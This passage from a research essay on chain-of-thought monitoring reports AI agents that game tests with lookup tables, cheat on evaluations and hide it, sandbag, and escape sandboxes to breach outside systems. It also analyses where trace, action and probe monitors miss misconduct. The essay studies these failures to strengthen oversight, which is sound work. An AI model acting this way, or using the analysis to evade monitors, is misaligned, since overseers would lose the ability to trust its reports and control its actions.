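The researchers call this "replacement", in which training changes both the trace and the behaviour. They distinguish it from "revelation", in which the behaviour stays the same and the trace exposes it. When they swapped traces between the old and new models, they found that most of the improvement came from new traces that would also have led the old model to write correct code. This is evidence on the causal criterion, since changing the trace changed the code. The result is good news for an overseer, but training on the trace also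 altered the behaviour that the overseer wanted to observe.

The method also worked on the customer-support model. Denials of defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor now caught 93.1% of them. For the model trained to write short traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost legibility and coverage on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on other questions, as little as 24% on competition mathematics.

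There is less evidence that the repaired traces have more influence on the answers. In the shortened model, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%. The uncertainty in each figure is larger than this increase.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* starts from the causal criterion and leaves the reward unchanged. Its methods alter how a model learns from each attempt, so that training strengthens the route from prompt to trace to answer rather than a shortcut from prompt to answer. One method, the update mask, prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during parameter updates. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the trace contribute directly to the update. When the model later answers questions, it runs as usual.

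The researchers tested this on Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, which were rewarded for passing visible tests when repairing faulty code. Under ordinary training, the models learned to submit a lookup table of expected results, much like the billing agent, and almost never mentioned it in their traces. With CoT Gradient or the update mask, the models kept cheating, but their traces usually revealed it. Unlike the repaired coding model, these models mostly changed their traces rather than their behavior. A third method, which blocked only the learning signal along the direct route from prompt to answer, had little effect here.

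The main measure of exposure was whether the trace of a cheating attempt contained lookup code. A trace that drafts the submitted program would meet this test, so the method may have led the model to copy its program into the trace, which an information reward could also encourage. A monitor could learn from such a trace what the model was about to submit, but might not learn that the aim was to pass the tests.

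Experiments on arithmetic give better evidence that the trace has a causal role. The prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, a model followed the guess, but its trace didn't mention doing so. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace. The answer responded mainly to the prompt after ordinary training. After training with CoT Gradient or either mask, the trace affected the answer roughly as much as the prompt, or more.

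The effect also extended to hints that were absent from training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed them about as often with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training. But ordinary training made it less and less likely to mention a hint it followed, while CoT Gradient kept about 90% of such hints visible in the trace. The 90% figure comes from the looser of two measures, which doesn't require the trace to credit the hint, so a trace might include the hinted number without the explanation that the disclosure criterion requires.

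### Training a model to acknowledge influences

The third approach trains for disclosure directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* uses pairs of prompts that differ in one added element, such as a medical finding, a tentative answer, pressure to fail a test or an incentive to deceive. In the simplest version, a copy of the model receives private instructions to describe how it uses or rejects the added element. Another model screens the responses, and the original model then learns to write such traces without the instructions. A second version uses reinforcement learning, with separate judges for the trace and the final answer. In a third, the instructed copy gives feedback on the original model's own responses.

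The researchers trained several models this way and tested them on twelve tasks with more than one monitor. They calculated two scores, an upper one based on the highest detection rate consistent with the data and a lower one based on the lowest. Scores generally improved for all three versions, but the two did not always improve together. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic problems with a planted answer, the upper score rose by 12.45 points under the third version, while the lower score fell by 6.22.

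A disagreement like this can arise even if the monitor is no better at finding influences. Suppose it reports an influence in 60% of the planted answers both before and after training, but the share of planted answers known to be due to the cue falls from 90% to 75% because the model now follows the cue less. The highest possible detection rate then rises from 67% to 80%, while the lowest falls from 56% to 47%. A developer who looked only at the upper score would attribute the improvement to the traces, when it came from the change in the model's answers.

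The main danger is rote acknowledgement, which Zaman and Srivastava warned of when they criticized hint tests. In the earlier example, the billing agent mentioned special-casing the tests in 80% of its cheating runs and 5% of its honest ones. If training raised both figures to 100%, a monitor couldn't use the mention to tell cheating runs from honest ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* partly guards against this. Its instructed copy also describes cases where it rejects the added element or the element has no effect, and its scores penalize monitors that report an influence when the answer doesn't match the target.

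A less obvious problem is that the instructed copy has no better access to what influenced it than the original model does. In the simplest version, the screening checks that each description is clear and fits the answer, but not that it is true. A model trained on such examples could learn to describe an influence fluently but be wrong about how it worked. An account that named the right influence would still help a monitor looking for it. But if the account wrongly said that the model had considered the cue and rejected it, training would have replaced an omission with a false explanation.

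## What a monitor can be trusted to catch under each criterion

An overseer who only wants to block bad code is harmed little if the trace mentions the tests but gives a false account of how they influenced the billing agent. The false account is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know why the agent cheated or how it will behave on the next job.

### What each use requires

To stop the billing function before anyone uses it, a monitor only needs text that tends to differ between runs that end in a table of fixed values and runs that don't. Trace B provides this, and trace C may provide it to a careful reader. The evidence also has to arrive in time, and a trace has an advantage over the code because the model writes it first, so an overseer can step in before the model carries out its plan.

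To attribute a motive or a bias, a monitor needs disclosure in the trace or other evidence of the influence. It can't tell from the finished code whether the agent gamed the tests or misread the specification. This matters because a clearer specification would fix a misreading but not gaming. If the agent writes in its trace that the tests only cover April and early May, that is direct evidence of gaming, though not proof. Rerunning the task with different tests can check that evidence, and can supply evidence when the trace contains none.

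Predicting an agent's behavior in a new situation requires a causal link between its stated reason and what it does, even if writing the reason down had no effect. If the agent in trace B wrote its code to pass the tests, the overseer can predict that it will write a special case for June once a June test replaces the April one. A correlation without such a link is less dependable. Suppose the agent tends to discuss the tests, and also to cheat, whenever the prompt displays them. The discussion would then predict cheating well until a developer moved the tests to a separate file, where the agent might find them and cheat without discussing them.

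An overseer can correct the agent by editing its trace only if the trace meets the causal criterion, and trace B does not. Editing trace A might still fail, because the agent could write the plan again or work around the change, so the overseer would have to check the code after every edit.

### Four kinds of misconduct

The table applies these requirements to four kinds of conduct. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far.

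| Conduct | What the overseer most needs | Suspicious trace | Clean trace | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned misconduct over many steps | Information about the act | Strong reason to intervene | Some reassurance, if the model can't plan the act without writing | Logs of actions and network traffic |
| Quick shortcuts, such as the billing cheat | Information about the act | Useful when it occurs | Little reassurance | The code itself and hidden tests |
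| Bias toward a user's view | Disclosure of the influence | Useful if the trace credits the view | Almost no reassurance | Reruns with the view removed or reversed |
| Deliberate underperformance | Disclosure of the aim | Strong reason to distrust the score | Little reassurance | Other ways of drawing out the model's ability |

A clean trace is most reassuring about planned misconduct, because of the argument from necessity. But models can now do more without writing out their reasoning, a trend the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese press account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics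 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These results don't show that Astra could plan sabotage without writing out the plan.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words, so long plans should remain easier to detect than short ones. The test didn't measure how often models would leave content out without being told to.

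Long plans also leave more evidence in a model's actions. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations, but it missed more of the simpler ones. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape.

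Models often take quick shortcuts without discussing them in the trace. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and that all five cheated. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions or probed the evaluation software. Often they did not reason about the cheating in their traces, and some wrote almost nothing before the step that AISI's monitor flagged. In other cases a model considered whether an action counted as cheating and then took it anyway, which would give a monitor clear grounds for an alarm. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. If most of the missed attempts had no reasoning about the cheating in their traces, such traces are more common than the flagged cases suggest.

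Questioning the model afterwards helps only somewhat. Guan and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that asking follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them made misconduct easier to detect. But in AISI's tests, models that had cheated named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

Bias toward a user's view is harder to detect from a trace because there may be no harmful act to find. A recommendation that matches the user's politics could be the one the model would have given anyway, and the experiments with preference cues showed that models often adopt a preference without saying so. An overseer can rerun the question with the opposite preference. If the recommendation changes to match, that establishes the influence without relying on the trace. However, reruns only test influences that someone has thought to vary. Traces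 are still worth reading because they occasionally reveal an influence that nobody suspected.

When a model underperforms deliberately, its output reveals little about the cause. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. With underperformance, it often is. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, personally thinks monitors can usually catch models that do bad things deliberately, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the models admit it. Taylor thinks it is usually much harder when a model isn't aware of the trait investigators are looking for, as with, for example, AISI's most difficult "sandbagging" models, which researchers built to underperform. Better disclosure wouldn't help monitors catch these models, because a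 model can't disclose an aim that it doesn't represent to itself.

### Alarm and assurance

According to several rows of the table, a suspicious trace is useful and a clean one is nearly worthless. The billing agent example shows how both can be true of the same monitor.

In the earlier calculation, the agent cheated in 20% of runs, and references to special-casing the tests appeared in the traces of 80% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 800 have no such reference, and the agent cheated in 40 of these. The probability that the agent cheated therefore falls from 20% to 5% when the trace has no reference to special-casing, and rises to 80% when it has one.

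Now suppose that the agent mentions the special cases in only 40% of its cheating runs. The monitor raises 120 alarms, and 80 of them, or two thirds, are still correct. But the 880 clean traces now include 120 cheats, so a clean trace lowers the chance of cheating only from 20% to about 14%, which is not much better than having no monitor.

| Cheating runs with a mention | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are correct | Clean traces from cheating runs |
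|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 5% |
| 40% | 120 | 67% | 14% |
| 10% | 60 | 33% | 19% |

The difference is easier to see in odds. Let s be the share of cheating runs with a mention and f the share of honest runs with one. Then

odds of cheating after an alarm = prior odds × s / f

odds of cheating after a clean trace = prior odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

The prior odds of cheating are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Halving the detection rate s from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the odds of cheating after an alarm, from 4 to 2, so cheating is still the more likely explanation. The same change triples the odds after a clean trace, from about 0.05 to 0.16. An alarm can therefore be credible with a mediocre s if the false-alarm rate f is small, but a clean trace is reassuring only if s is close to 1.

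A monitor's miss rate is also much harder to measure than the accuracy of its alarms. An overseer who runs each flagged function with June as the input learns within minutes whether the alarm was correct. Nothing prompts the same check on an unflagged trace, so ordinary use of the monitor doesn't reveal the miss rate, which assurance depends on.

Counting alarms doesn't reveal it either. If alarms fall from 200 to 120 per 1,000 runs, the agent may be mentioning its cheats half as often, or it may be mentioning them as often as before but cheating in only about 9% of runs. The share of correct alarms would be 67% in the first case and 62% in the second, a difference too small to detect with 120 alarms. A developer who had trained the agent to avoid alarms, as Baker and colleagues did with theirs, could easily take the drop as a success.

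The acceptable level of remaining risk depends on what the agent can do. A 5% chance that a billing function is useless may be acceptable if someone tests it again before release, but a 5% risk would be intolerable for an agent that could delete a company's backups.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in a post of 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, the system has four layers:

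- Probes on the model's activations screen for anything potentially concerning. They are set to catch as much as possible, at the cost of some false alarms.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent goes through the available transcripts, reconstructs what happened, and can run code to check the evidence.
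- For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcripts with network logs and other records from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI has separate investigators for security and for alignment. The security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. The alignment investigators look for conduct that may merit research even if it poses no immediate risk. The security investigators can do much of their job with any evidence that helps them detect an act, whereas the alignment investigators will more often need to understand what influenced the model.

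The system also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes on for further review, which partly remedies unseen misses. For the billing agent, a 5% audit of the 880 clean runs would cover 44 of them and should include about six cheats, enough to show that something is wrong. Rare misconduct is much harder to find this way. If the agent cheated in 2% of runs and mentioned it in 40% of those, 1,000 runs would include 12 cheats with clean traces, and a 5% audit would include none of them more than half the time. An audit can also find only what the second reviewer can recognize, so OpenAI's random sample tests the probes but doesn't count cheats that the AI reviewer also misses.

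OpenAI tried the system on a real case, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Monitoring should work best on misconduct like this, which was clearly planned and took many steps.

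When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the actual incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

The replay is good evidence that the system can raise an alarm in time. It is weaker evidence that the system would do so next time, because OpenAI strengthened it after the incident, knowing what the attack looked like. The replay also covers only one incident and doesn't measure how many false alarms the same settings would produce on ordinary work.

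The replay also doesn't show how much the traces contributed. The system reads actions as well as reasoning, and probably read activations too, since NDTV Profit lists only frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as skipping the probes. A sandbox escape is also visible in the commands an agent runs. To measure the traces' contribution, OpenAI could replay the same records without them, keep the false-alarm rate the same, and see how much later the alert came. The traces probably did help, because *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, found in other tests that monitors of reasoning outperform monitors of actions alone in practical settings.

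In a live case from September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet, Business Today reports. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay in one respect, since nobody could have designed the monitor around that incident beforehand. But it has the same limitation, because a monitor could have seen the action without reading the trace.

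Detection was also only part of the problem in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs, including a security tool's alert as early as 27 June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that safeguards the company already used in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. So more informative traces might have made little difference unless someone had read the alerts and responded. The new system tries to address this with high-priority alerts that typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. OpenAI's human reviewers don't routinely see flagged cases from the outside customers who get an adapted version.

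OpenAI also tries to keep its traces informative. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, so that the model doesn't learn to hide misconduct to protect its reward. The drawback is that successful cheating is still rewarded. That may be acceptable if the developer can use the flagged samples to fix the environment that allowed the cheating. If the developer doesn't, training will keep rewarding it, though the monitor might still detect it.

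### What a safety case needs from a monitor

Alarms can help stop an incident in progress. Safety cases also require assurance, because they have to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's safety cases rest partly on monitorability, so OpenAI can't treat a monitor purely as a source of alarms.

If a safety case relies on clean traces, it needs an estimate of how often the monitor misses the conduct in question. That estimate has to come from cases that resemble deployment and in which someone knows the truth by other means. Baker and colleagues had such cases because a text search could find the two hacks, but their monitor's success rate can't be applied to cheating that no text search would find, or to a model that has since learned to put less in its chain of thought.

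In *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine how such estimates might go out of date. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They regard the trace as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight. It works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but it isn't sufficient. The experts disagreed about whether action monitoring would be enough to prevent harm if combined with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that whether it is enough affects how much evidence developers need that the model itself is aligned.

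AISI's later sandbox experiment bears on that disagreement. If almost half of a model's escape attempts can succeed without alerting an action monitor, that monitor isn't enough by itself, at least in a weak sandbox. But most developers wouldn't choose the weakest sandbox, and the experiment didn't measure how many of those escapes a monitor would have caught if it had also read the traces.

Taylor's summary of the May report recommends that developers state which properties of the model their safety claims depend on and project whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". For example, a developer might find mentions in 80% of the billing agent's cheating runs and write that a clean trace leaves a 5% chance of cheating. If that chance rose to 14% after another round of training, the document would still give the old figure and the monitor's alarms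 would still be mostly correct. To notice the change, the developer would have to repeat the measurement on known cheats after each round of training.

### Stating what the evidence supports

Li and colleagues propose a format that would make such dependencies visible. Every claim about oversight would come with a licensing statement, where "licensing" means that the evidence justifies a particular use. The statement would list the property claimed, the kind of trace examined, and the chain of evidence from the model through the trace and the output to the monitor, with each link marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are only assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

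Their example applies this to the study of expert opinions. A university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers to misleading claims of authority. Li and colleagues mark the link from the model to the trace as unsupported, because they could not match what the traces said about the expert to anything inside the model. The university therefore may not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. It may treat the answer as based on that reasoning only if it assumes, without a test, that the answer depends on the trace. It may use the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases, because the monitor was right in all 22 test cases.

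That last verdict is too generous because the monitor easily beats a baseline that always guesses "unchanged" but doesn't beat one that checks the final answer against the answer key, which the monitor also had. Li and colleagues do ask researchers to report the baseline along with the type of monitor, its performance and the test cases. In this example, comparing the monitor with the stronger baseline would remove the evidence that the trace helped.

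For the billing agent, the format separates two claims that a developer might otherwise merge. The first is that a mention of special-casing justifies holding back the code. Measured rates of 80% and 5% would license this claim, whether or not the trace caused the cheat or described it accurately. The second is that a clean trace leaves only a 5% chance of cheating. Right after the measurement, this claim is licensed for similar tasks. Once training resumes, it becomes conditional on the agent still mentioning 80% of its cheats. If a new test shows that the agent mentions only 40% of them, the second claim is no longer licensed, but the first still is.

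Li and colleagues accept that better models may well make better monitors, but point out that better monitors are harder to certify. This complicates the common objection that stronger monitors will close the gap. Once a monitor may exceed human experts, agreement with those experts can no longer prove it right, and researchers need another source of truth, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works. For the billing cheat, they can simply run the function on June. Deliberate underperformance and bias have no equally simple check, which is partly why the table gives so little weight to clean traces in those cases.

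### The case for internal evidence

If traces are becoming less informative, overseers might rely more on activations, and there are some good reasons to do so. Activations exist even when the model writes nothing, so they could help catch quick shortcuts, which traces often don't mention. Using them doesn't require the model to disclose an influence. In the experiments on hinted questions, probes matched or beat a small text monitor on traces that did not mention the hint.

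The case for probes is weaker where an overseer lacks labelled examples. Those probes had thousands of them, while the misconduct that overseers fear most is rare or has never occurred. Probes trained on one kind of rationalization often failed on another. Training may also change how a model represents a concept. Developers would then need to retrain the probe after each update, just as the billing agent's developer would need to measure mentions again. Taylor lists such drift among the things researchers should measure. The May report calls methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop. It says that developers are starting to use simple probes in products, but that more advanced methods aren't mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

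Probes and reasoning traces also differ in how useful they are after an alarm. A probe returns a score, whereas trace A shows which periods the code covers and why. According to Taylor's summary, reasoning traces are among the most compelling evidence that decision-makers need to act. A security team alerted at night can do more with a readable plan than with a high score, even if both are equally accurate. OpenAI's design seems sensible in this respect, since it uses probes to choose what to examine and leaves the judgment to reviewers that read text and actions.

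Internal evidence is most useful for assurance, as a second check on clean traces. How much it adds depends on whether the two methods miss the same cases. Suppose the billing agent mentions 40% of its cheats, as before, and the developer adds a probe that catches 60% of cheats and flags 10% of honest runs. If the two methods miss cheats independently, both miss 48 of the 200. A run that both methods pass then has about a 7% chance of being a cheat, compared with 14% for the trace alone. If the trace also omits every cheat that the probe misses, both miss 80 cheats and the chance is about 10%. In either case, the number of honest runs flagged rises from 40 to 116 if false alarms are independent.

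The two methods could easily miss many of the same cheats. A cheat that takes almost no thought may leave little in the trace and only a faint signal in the activations. Training that penalized alarms from both methods could also teach a model to evade both. AISI's May report therefore recommends keeping some sources of evidence out of training, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. Developers can measure the overlap by running both methods on known cheats and counting how many escape both, which they couldn't learn from each method's accuracy alone.
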